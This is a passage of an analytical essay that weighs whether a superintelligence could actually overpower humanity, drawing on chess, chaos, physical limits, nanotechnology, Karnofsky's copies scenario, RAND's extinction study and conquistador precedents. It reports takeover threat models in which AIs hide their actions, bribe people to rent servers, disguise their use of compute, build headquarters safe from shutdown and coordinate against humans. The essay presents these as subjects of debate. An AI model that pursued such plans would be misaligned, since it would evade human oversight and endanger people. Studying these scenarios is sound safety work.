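For evidence, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's cognitive test scores from army entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But in the same data, chief executives of the smallest companies scored only 0.4 above average, and scores rose with company size. Cognitive ability may well help people get to the top of large organisations, even if other qualities help more. We can also infer little from the scores about minds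 far outside the human range, as Yudkowsky said of Chollet's evidence from IQ.

Barak and Edelman's second argument is that AI systems are hard to train on long tasks. Suppose a system gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward in about 37 per cent of tasks with 100 steps, but in only one in 23,000 with 1,000 steps, so it will have very little to learn from. Chess programs can get round this by going back to an earlier position and trying something else, which nobody can do with a political campaign. When Barak and Edelman wrote, training by reward had achieved little outside games. It has since become a standard way to improve AI at programming and mathematics, but mostly on tasks whose answers somebody can check fairly soon, as one would expect from their argument.

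One reader objected to the division between short and long tasks because scientists pursue programmes that last decades. The reader's example was Richard Hamilton, whose outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, eventually led to Grigori Perelman's proof. A machine that was very good at research might therefore also be good at some long-term planning.

Another reader replied that an AI needs only one strategy that beats us, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible strategy fails. They don't need to show that much, because they claim only that success is unlikely. But the reply is stronger outside chess, where the rules aren't fixed. A new weapon or a way into every bank's computers is the kind of technical product Barak and Edelman expect AI to be best at, and whoever had it might not need a subtle ten-year plan. Their best answer is that people's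 own AI tools would be looking for the same weaknesses. Whether those tools would find and fix the weaknesses first is an open question, and the chess comparison doesn't help answer it.

An AI could also gather resources before it acted. Leela does something like this when it is a rook down. It keeps the position complicated, reduces the deficit a little at a time and waits for a serious mistake. An AI could similarly earn money and gain influence by being useful. It wouldn't need to predict the distant future to do this, because money and influence help in most futures. People might also willingly give a helpful AI more and more control, whereas Leela's opponents don't willingly give back material.

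Patience could also hurt the machine, though. If each of a hundred steps carried a 1 per cent risk of discovery, the machine would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing them all in secret. Its opponents would also be getting better tools during that time. Waiting helps the machine only if it gains strength faster than they do and its preparations look like ordinary business.

Handicap chess is a better model here than an even game against Stockfish. It supports the claim that a much more skilled player can beat strong opponents who start with more, and that they may not see how until it is too late. But the handicap makes the result much harder to predict, so the comparison doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that a superintelligence would crush us. Even experts find it hard to judge how much material a difference in skill can overcome. After Nakamura lost at knight odds,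 Kaufman wrote in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that he thought a rook would be the right handicap for Nakamura in blitz. Kaufman had been studying the program's games for months, but Nakamura lost the rook-odds match by five points.

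## What can no amount of intelligence do?

Outside chess too, some things are impossible at any level of skill. Physical laws limit speed, energy and computation. In some systems, tiny errors grow until forecasting becomes impossible. Some problems have too many possible answers to check one by one, and some questions need data that nobody has collected. Few defenders of the capability premise deny that such limits exist, and the dispute is about how far above human ability they lie.

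### Limits we can calculate

Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second and nothing travels faster, so a signal that follows the Earth's surface to the far side of the planet takes at least a fifteenth of a second. A machine with parts on several continents could not coordinate them any faster. Energy limits computation as well. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information costs at least this much:

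minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Brains and current computers are far from these limits. The fastest human nerves carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light, and today's chips use thousands of times more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. So critics are right that a superintelligence must obey physics, but this rules out very little.

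Chaotic systems have much lower ceilings. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses an idealised pinball table for AI Impacts. Three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius, stand 5 cm apart. If two balls set off on parallel paths a hair's breadth apart, they hit a bumper at slightly different points on its curve and leave at slightly different angles, so the gap between them widens before they reach the next one. If R is the radius and L the distance between bumpers, then:

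error after N bounces ≥ (2L ÷ R)^N × error at the start

With these figures the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is too large to tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from positioning the ball to within less than an atom's width, so Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

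If we can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, we can forecast about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times finer, but it adds only about nine more. Similar arithmetic applies to any chaotic system. If errors grow by a factor of 2.718 in each "error-growth time", measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about 14 error-growth times, because 2.718¹⁴ is roughly a million.

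Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back. This lets them control the ball by keeping it away from the bumpers, where they can't predict its path. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, describes a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. Nobody can predict its free swing for long, but a rapid vibration will hold it upright. AI Impacts points out elsewhere that the statistics of chaotic motion may stay predictable even when the details don't, as with a long series of coin tosses.

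So Pinker is right that no real machine could be Laplace's demon, but a machine wouldn't have to be one to steer events. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another LessWrong post, replies that intelligence is more about steering than predicting. But steering takes access and constant correction. The engineer has access through a motor on the pendulum's pivot. A machine trying to steer a government would need comparable access, and each correction would give people another chance to notice what it was doing.

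The third limit is how quickly the number of possible answers grows. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible answers. A million is about 2²⁰, so a million times more computing power lets an exhaustive search handle only 20 more choices, such as 70 instead of 50. A computer that tried a billion billion encryption keys a second would take about eleven trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and one a million times faster would take eleven million years. For 256-bit keys, erasing just one bit per key would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules at Landauer's theoretical minimum, while the Sun gives off about 10³⁴ joules a year.

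Few practical problems require an exhaustive search, though. A delivery company can use a short route even if it isn't the shortest. Chess engines beat every human although nobody has solved chess. Approximation works in these cases because a nearly right answer is nearly as good as the right one, and often helps in finding it. But encryption is designed so that a nearly right key is as useless as any other wrong key. A cleverer attacker would have to look for a flaw in the software or steal the key.

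### Three frames of a falling apple

The limit on data has produced the liveliest argument, much of it about Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). The story imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. Stars across the galaxy start to brighten and dim, one a second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which they work out form a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have a fairly good theory of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions of space. Much later, people discover that the senders are slow and not very bright. The humans talk their way onto the senders' internet, solve that world's version of protein folding and trick someone into mixing vials that produce nanomachines. All this takes half a billion years for humanity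 and three days for the senders.

The humans stand for a fast AI and the senders for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. The story is the source of his claim about three frames of a falling apple and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He accepts the theoretical limit that one can't expect a new bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Ten bits can therefore pick out one of 1,024 equally likely theories, and a video contains millions of bits. But the bits have to be relevant to the question, and a thousand frames of a black screen would not favour any theory of gravity over another.

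titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, examined the claim in 2023 by asking what the frames would contain. The first few are worth a great deal. If the apple turns a little, the markings near its centre shift further than those near its edge, and a clever observer could infer a solid object in three dimensions. Two frames give a speed, and a third can show that the speed is changing. After that the returns shrink quickly, because frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. And many theories of why the apple falls predict the same pictures.

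| Rival theories | What would separate them | Would three frames do? |
|---|---|---|
| A flat moving pattern, or a solid object | How the markings shift as the apple turns | Yes, if it turns |
| Steady speed, or acceleration | The apple's position at three moments | Yes, roughly |
| Masses attract each other, or the room is in an accelerating spaceship | The pull between two objects in the room | No |
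| Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, or by some other rule | The pull at very different distances | No |
| Newton's gravity, or Einstein's | Mercury's orbit, or starlight passing close to the Sun | No |

Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With no other forces acting on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, around a million times less than a typical webcam could detect. (titotal gives a tenth of this distance because of an error in dividing by the mass, but the movement is undetectable either way.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a sealed enclosure, and nobody collects data like that by accident. Choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's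 is harder still, because their predictions differ by only about a hundredth of a degree per century for Mercury's orbit and by less than one part in a billion for an apple's fall.

titotal's illustrations had a trick in them. The post opened with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invited readers to think about how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from them. Both turned out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

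Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he said only that relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, whereas titotal took him to mean that the machine would give it a fairly high probability. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it, so a powerful mind might well write down his equations while listing possible worlds. But it would also list an enormous number of other theories that fit the frames equally well, and it couldn't build anything that depended on knowing which was true. Einstein trusted his theory before the eclipse of 1919 confirmed it, but by then he knew a great deal of physics that no picture of an apple contains.

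titotal wins the argument about the apple, then, though it is a narrow victory. As titotal concedes, no real AI would be so short of data. It would start with nearly everything people have published, including Cavendish's results. What matters in practice is how many undiscovered things one could work out from the data we already have, and how many would require a new experiment.

### Building with single atoms

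This matters most to the debate in the case of molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects by positioning individual atoms or molecules. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a sceptical LessWrong post, quotes Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI makes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and atoms from the air. The machines spread on the wind, hide in people's blood and attack at a set time.

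The best reason to think such machines are possible is that living cells already do something similar. A bacterium is a microscopic machine that copies itself from simple ingredients, so that much is physically possible. Evolution could only build from what earlier organisms already had, and it never produced stiff, diamond-like parts, whose bonds are much stronger than the weak forces that hold a protein in shape. A designer could start with proteins ordered from a laboratory, as the humans in Yudkowsky's story do, and use them to build the first tools.

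Sceptics reply that cells show only that soft molecules jostling in water can do this. *Grey goo is unlikely* includes the objection that an atom won't simply go where you put it. A group of other atoms has to hold it and make it react in the right way, and that group would be very like an enzyme. If that is correct, nanomachines would face many of the same constraints as bacteria.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, proposed a factory, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like products. Its members were almost all theorists. One of their simulations tested a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but the tool pulled the pair back off in four attempts out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time. The only experimental group,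 led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, couldn't settle whether the tool would work. Diamond was very hard to work with, a problem that the calculations about the tool hadn't predicted. After ten months the group had only a few blurry images of the diamond surface, so they switched to silicon.

Freitas and Merkle are now among the scientists at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, who have placed carbon atoms on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they did it. The team works at 4 degrees above absolute zero with molecules that stand upright on a surface, each holding two carbon atoms under an iodine cap. They first knock two hydrogen atoms off a silicon chip to leave a reactive spot, then remove the cap from a molecule. They bring the two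 together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the chip. When they pull back, the carbon breaks away from the molecule and stays on the chip.

The first pair went where it should in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The next three steps, which add a second pair and then lengthen both into chains of four atoms, worked 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. The company is reporting on its own technique, but the result weakens the objection about enzymes, since the team controlled the reaction with a fairly simple molecule and a mechanical push. But multiplying the four success rates gives only about a 70 per cent chance of getting all eight atoms right. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 tries, and a bacterium contains about a hundred billion atoms. A practical system would have to do many steps at once, and either be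 far more reliable or correct its mistakes.

No known law of nature forbids nanomachines. The obstacle is the number of experiments needed to develop them. A superintelligence would have an advantage here, because it could choose its experiments better and simulate more of them. But the two simulations of the carbon tool disagreed, and only laboratory work can show which one to trust. Like Kelly's charge of thinkism, the need for experiments counts mainly against the fastest scenarios.

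### How much does being smarter help?

Several critics have taken a more constructive approach to these limits by asking how high the returns to intelligence are in a given task. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He rejects the idea that they would transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but also the idea that they would add very little.

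Amodei borrows his framework from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Similarly, he expects five other things to limit very intelligent systems: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and complexity, physical law, and constraints from humans such as regulations and habits.

Suppose a medical project takes ten rounds of experiments, each with a month of thinking and a month of waiting for cells to grow. People would finish in twenty months. A machine that thought instantly would still need ten months for the cells to grow. If it could also replace seven of the rounds with simulations, it would finish in three months. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome other constraints in similar ways over time, but not the laws of physics.

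Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology, and that more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries at least ten times faster than now. One of his reasons is the history of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. This bears on the argument about the apple, because for much of that time biologists may have lacked an idea more than an experiment. Amodei has an obvious interest in high returns to intelligence, since his company sells AI, but CRISPR is still a good example.

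Amodei is writing about AI that people have made safe, and the human constraints he describes would limit a hostile machine less. It wouldn't wait for a regulator to approve a clinical trial, but it would have to deal with people trying to stop it. One reader in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* also doubted the other constraints, asking how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed them up or get around them. Nobody can be confident of that, but this uncertainty doesn't show that a way exists.

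Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, concentrates on prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. On the standard Bayesian account, a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as data comes in. Benthall finds four ways to predict better:

- **More accurate calculation.** Nobody can do better than a perfect update.
- **Faster calculation.** The hardware sets a maximum.
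- **Better starting probabilities.** A reasoner has no intelligent way to improve these without evidence.
- **Better data.** This has no obvious ceiling, but the reasoner has to go out and get it.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't become much better at prediction just by rewriting its own code. This matters for the argument he is answering, in which Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If the effort grows with intelligence and the resistance stays the same, growth is exponential. In an invented example, intelligence that rises by 10 per cent a month is multiplied by nearly 14,000 in a hundred months. But if the resistance grows as fast as the effort, the machine gains only a tenth of its original intelligence each month and is 11 times as intelligent after a hundred months.

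Benthall admits that this doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. He has shown that perfect calculation is a ceiling, but he hasn't shown that any machine is close to it, and a system with money could buy hardware and data. Still, the burden of proof is on whoever assumes that the resistance stays low. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that believers in rapid self-improvement have given too little support for their assumptions about growth.

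The political writer Richard Hanania considers diminishing returns the biggest problem with the case for doom. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), he argues that extra intelligence can be useless because a problem is either too easy or too hard. A genius understands five times five no better than anyone else. On bringing democracy to China, an adviser with an IQ of 120 will have more sensible ideas than one with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He also argues that no amount of intelligence, at least on the scale we are used to, would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and dream of playing football for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania suspects that most problems are too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help, and that we overlook this because we are obsessed with the narrow band of things that only some people can do.

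He also answers the suggestion that a machine could practise a takeover in simulation. Chess can be simulated exactly, but a simulated world is a guess about the real one that the machine would have to test against reality. Three people form 3 pairs and six form 15, so even a small society has a great many relationships to model. If the machine improvised instead, each step would be harder than the last, and people and other AIs would have time to respond.

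Hanania says his confidence is low and he is a novice on AI. His point about simulation is good. His point about hard problems is incomplete, because human failure doesn't show whether a problem is impossible or only beyond human ability. Xi's football career is also a poor model for a takeover, because it leaves only one acceptable result. One of Hanania's readers suggested that a machine could skip the subtle manipulation and engineer a lethal disease. That plan would need laboratory work and might fail, but it calls for skill in biology, where Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high.

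### How much room is left

Yudkowsky writes in *That Alien Message* that people assume anything bounded must have a bound of reasonable size. He points out that a supernova's power is bounded too, but a flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect anyone from it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that many arguments from chaos prove too much. If plans need predictions, and chaos makes the world unpredictable, then humans shouldn't be able to plan either. To defend the argument, a critic would have to claim that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which is hard to believe for anyone who expects science to keep advancing.

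Intelligence has limits, so anyone who says that a superintelligence could do literally anything is wrong. But how much better than humans a machine could be depends on the task. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses as well as any machine could. In pinball, Heninger thinks that a superintelligence with better cameras might predict better than us after 8 bounces, but it could never get beyond 12. Signals could travel millions of times faster in a machine than in our brains. Nobody has done a calculation like Heninger's for persuading people, breaking into computers or designing weapons, and we don't know how much better than us a machine could be at those.

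## Does a takeover need omnipotence or only enough advantage?

Many defenders of the capability premise reply that it is comparative. A superintelligence would need only to overcome the opposition it met, not to be able to do everything. The limits that bind every agent matter only if they would stop the machine before it had won. This is a good answer to critics who think the risk argument requires omnipotence. But it leaves open how much advantage is enough, which depends on what the machine is supposed to achieve.

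### What would count as winning

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. Human extinction is a third standard that doesn't exactly match either of them.

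| Standard | What the AI must be able to do | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Major strategic advantage | Cause at least ten million deaths | Winning, or surviving |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Gain control of the whole world | Killing everyone |
| Human extinction | Reach every last community | Ruling anyone |

Claiming that an AI would have a major advantage requires much less proof than claiming it would be omnipotent. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. An AI might need to excel at only one dangerous skill, such as designing diseases, breaking into computers or manipulating people. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that such abilities could appear in systems anywhere between narrow programs and full superintelligence.

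However, the four-line risk argument ends with a machine that overpowers humanity, and a major advantage supports only the weaker conclusion that AI could cause a terrible disaster. The nuclear example also has more to do with access than with intelligence, since the person's job makes them dangerous.

An AI that could count on reaching a decisive advantage would do best to wait for it. But Sotala imagines several AIs, each worried that another will move first. Suppose one of them has a 5 per cent chance of success today and expects only a 2 per cent chance next year, because a rival is gaining on it. If its only goal is success, it should act today. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still kill millions.

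### Three hundred million ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, does without superhuman genius altogether. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, starts from an AI that can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first one will have the hardware to run a great many copies:

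copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ (computing per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. With 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy, the formula gives about 300 million copies. That is around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money and rent hardware for more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, who would be a worry even if they weren't geniuses.

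This is a mechanism, and we can test its assumptions about numbers, coordination and access to the physical world.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing the training takes. If a human-level system needed a thousandth as much, the same formula would give about 300,000 copies. The less computing the first such system needs for training, the sooner it might arrive, but the smaller its initial population would be. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day to run its models. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take some 270 years, so Karnofsky's figure assumes an enormous increase in hardware.

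Epoch AI also counts workers more directly, using the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's models were producing each day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so the models would equal 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needs many more tokens than that to do a day's worth of human programming, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do. That is one AI worker for every 700 people of working age. If the number doubled every year, it would take between nine and ten years to reach 5 billion. Karnofsky's numbers are therefore possible, but one company's hardware in 2025 was probably far short of them.

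He assumes that the copies would cooperate and doesn't argue for it. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers what would happen. That is legitimate in an argument about what AIs could do, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of warning people about the plan, about 300 of them would do so. But copies of a single model aren't independent, so if one keeps quiet in a given situation, the others probably will too. Their conspiracy would be much easier to keep secret than one among 300 million people, but also much easier to detect if researchers could reliably get one copy to talk.

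Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as people catching AIs stealing or exploiting security holes. He doubts these would be enough to prevent a takeover, because AIs could start fighting very quickly once they saw a chance to win together, as people can in civil wars.

The copies would rely on humans for access to the physical world. They might use money, threats or promises of good treatment to recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. They might also disguise their use of a company's servers as the company's own work. Karnofsky thinks they could use these methods to set up a headquarters safe from shutdown, where they could develop weapons and build military robots. Criminals already bribe people and hide their activities on other people's computers, so the early steps are easy to believe. The step from a safe headquarters to an army that could beat everyone else's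 is much larger, and he describes it in much less detail.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a study of a harder task. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he explains that his team asked whether an AI could kill every human being. It concluded that firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads probably wouldn't be enough. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, though a combination of engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To succeed, the AI would need four things:

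- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

These are requirements for extinction, but a takeover could succeed with billions of people still alive. A nuclear war with many survivors would far exceed Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths, but it could destroy the power stations that the AI depended on. An AI that wanted to rule would have to run the stations itself or keep enough people obedient to run them.

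Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had escaped our control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plan. This is reasonable if nobody can ever regain control. But the capability premise is about whether the AI could make its escape permanent, and until it did, people could still switch off servers and cut cables.

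### Three small armies

Karnofsky's AIs grow until they rival humanity in numbers and resources. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, argues that a small force can win without first rivaling its opponents in numbers and resources. His evidence is the early sixteenth-century campaigns of the Spaniards Cortés and Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque.

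| Commander | His own men | What he took | What helped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 on landing | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Many thousands of local allies, smallpox |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire | Civil war, plague, allied Inca generals |
| Afonso, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, better ships, support from home |

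None of the conquistadors had weapons that made him invincible. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, and he credits the Europeans' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for example, promised to come in peace and then took the Inca emperor hostage, as Cortés had done with the Aztec emperor.

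Kokotajlo concludes that conquest consists largely of persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings allies who help win the next, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all his opponents at once. An army of 1,000 that doubled with each victory would number 128,000 after seven victories.

Historians' accounts also cause trouble for Kokotajlo's argument here. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so about 99% of his soldiers were local. One commenter on the talk cites Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to show that Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples looking for allies against the strongest power among them. On this view, the fall of the Aztecs was mostly a local war from which a small foreign force emerged dominant. The commenter adds that the Spaniards at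 first ruled through local elites and the existing system of tribute, and took an extremely long time to establish direct control. In Peru, by Kokotajlo's own account, Spanish dominance was complete only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike. We should therefore be careful with stories in which cunning Spaniards outwit naive locals.

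Other readers thought Kokotajlo had neglected disease, which Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493* both emphasise. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, had predicted in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* that disease mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the number of Inca troops and setting off the civil war. After reading several histories, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. He argues that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success.

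Afonso, however, wanted only ports. Cortés and Pizarro brought down whole empires, but amid plague and with a lot of local help. None of the three cases shows a few hundred men defeating a healthy, united empire by themselves. The evidence gives much stronger support to Kokotajlo's fallback claim that a moderate advantage is enough when there is also chaos to exploit.

It is harder to say how often such an advantage is enough. Kokotajlo recalls perhaps a dozen other expeditions that wandered the Americas and starved without finding much. One reader asked why small organisations don't take over countries today, and suggested they might fear punishment by powerful states or see too little profit in it. Another observed that large premodern empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. AI copies might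 not have the problems with distance and language that made such empires hard to hold together, but they would be dealing with modern states.

The cases do show that an attacker can start with very little if it can turn its opponents against each other and take over institutions that already work. Kokotajlo suggests imagining people with AI advisers defeating other people, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. For that to happen, the AI's allies would have to find it useful enough to rely on despite any suspicion of it.

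### Enough against whom?

"Enough advantage" can be as empty as "smarter", because if it means whatever an AI would need to win, then an AI with enough advantage wins by definition. To make a claim about the world, a defender of the argument has to name the opponent, the resources on each side and the time available. *Superintelligence FAQ* partly does this. It calls intelligence an awesome advantage when "compounded over enough time and space", and gives the example of a lone human among lions, who has neither. Sotala adds that how good an AI would need to be at biological warfare depends on how well the world can defend against it. The same AI could therefore be a mortal threat in one decade and a manageable one in the next. Karnofsky names the whole world's combined forces as the opponent and gives figures for the AI side, but he is vague about the time.

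Critics also object that the defenders will have AI. Barak and Edelman made this point about long-term strategy, and it applies equally to finding software flaws or developing vaccines. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among companies and governments won't help if their AIs side with each other against us. His answer depends on the supposition that the AIs would coordinate, and AIs with different goals might have as much reason to fight each other as to fight us. Kokotajlo replies that an AI only slightly better than the rest might still win. But Cortés had a slight advantage over people who had never met anything like him, whereas defenders with similar AIs could study the attacker's methods in advance. Defenders' AIs would make a decisive advantage much harder to reach, but would do less to prevent a major one, because a single successful attack could be enough for a catastrophe.

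Power also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period when an AI is too weak to kill us from the later period when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers will have only one chance to make it safe. Barnett and colleagues object that there is a long continuum between powerless agents and agents that can easily take over the world. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off like a tool but which couldn't easily conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through this middle range too, so people can observe and correct problems.

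Karnofsky moves from AIs that we can't shut down to AIs that can overpower us. Microsoft is a problem for this step, because we have long been unable to shut it down, yet it is nowhere near able to overpower us.

One reply is that Microsoft consists of people with different goals, most of whom would refuse an order to attack their neighbours. Microsoft's harmlessness is therefore weak evidence about millions of copies of an AI that shared a goal. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* also says that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. Bostrom's nearest category is collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

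Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that growing slowly wouldn't make AIs safe. They compare AIs to enslaved dragons, which could all turn on us once mature, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. This answer defeats the analogy, but a system that behaved well only because it was weak would still give its developers little misbehavior to correct.

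People might also fail to use the time they had. Sotala describes a gradual takeover in which companies and governments hand one decision after another to AIs because it benefits them. Everyone knows this is risky, but eventually too much depends on the AIs for people to take the decisions back. In another of his scenarios, an AI officially only advises Google, which keeps following the advice until the company is too powerful for society to stop. Both scenarios depend on people's choices, and neither involves a sudden leap in power.

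### A test for designers

Omnipotence appears in the AI safety literature as part of a rule for engineers. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something terrible, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure that it will never have such power. Similarly, if NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, its engineers would conclude that something was wrong with the code, even if no such alignment was due for a century.

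The test exposes assumptions that designers might not know they are making. If programmers plan to watch an AI and press a pause button when it becomes more powerful, they assume it can't gain power faster than they can react. A design that passes the test would have the AI detect the new ability itself and wait for approval. Similarly, a list of forbidden plans fails if the AI finds a harmful plan that isn't on it. A list of permitted plans keeps the AI from using new options until somebody approves them.

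This is a conservative rule, not a forecast. An engineer who designs a bridge for several times the expected load isn't predicting that much traffic. A satnav whose only goal was to make your journey as short as possible would fail the test, because an omnipotent one might get rid of all the other drivers. That is a reason to specify its goal better, but not a reason to fear ordinary satnavs.

Arbital distinguishes omnipotence from a sufficient advantage. Yudkowsky calls estimating an AI's actual capabilities "a reasonable project" and recommends further barriers in case the safe design fails. One is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, which would be pointless against a machine that could do anything. A commenter called Paul questioned whether designers need to prepare for one AI system, or one part of a system, becoming vastly more powerful than the others. He thought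 such gaps unlikely, and argued that designers can sometimes say fairly precisely how large a gap would be safe. Yudkowsky answered that in that case the system should detect when a gap becomes too large and stop, a test they could both use even if they disagreed about how likely such a gap was.

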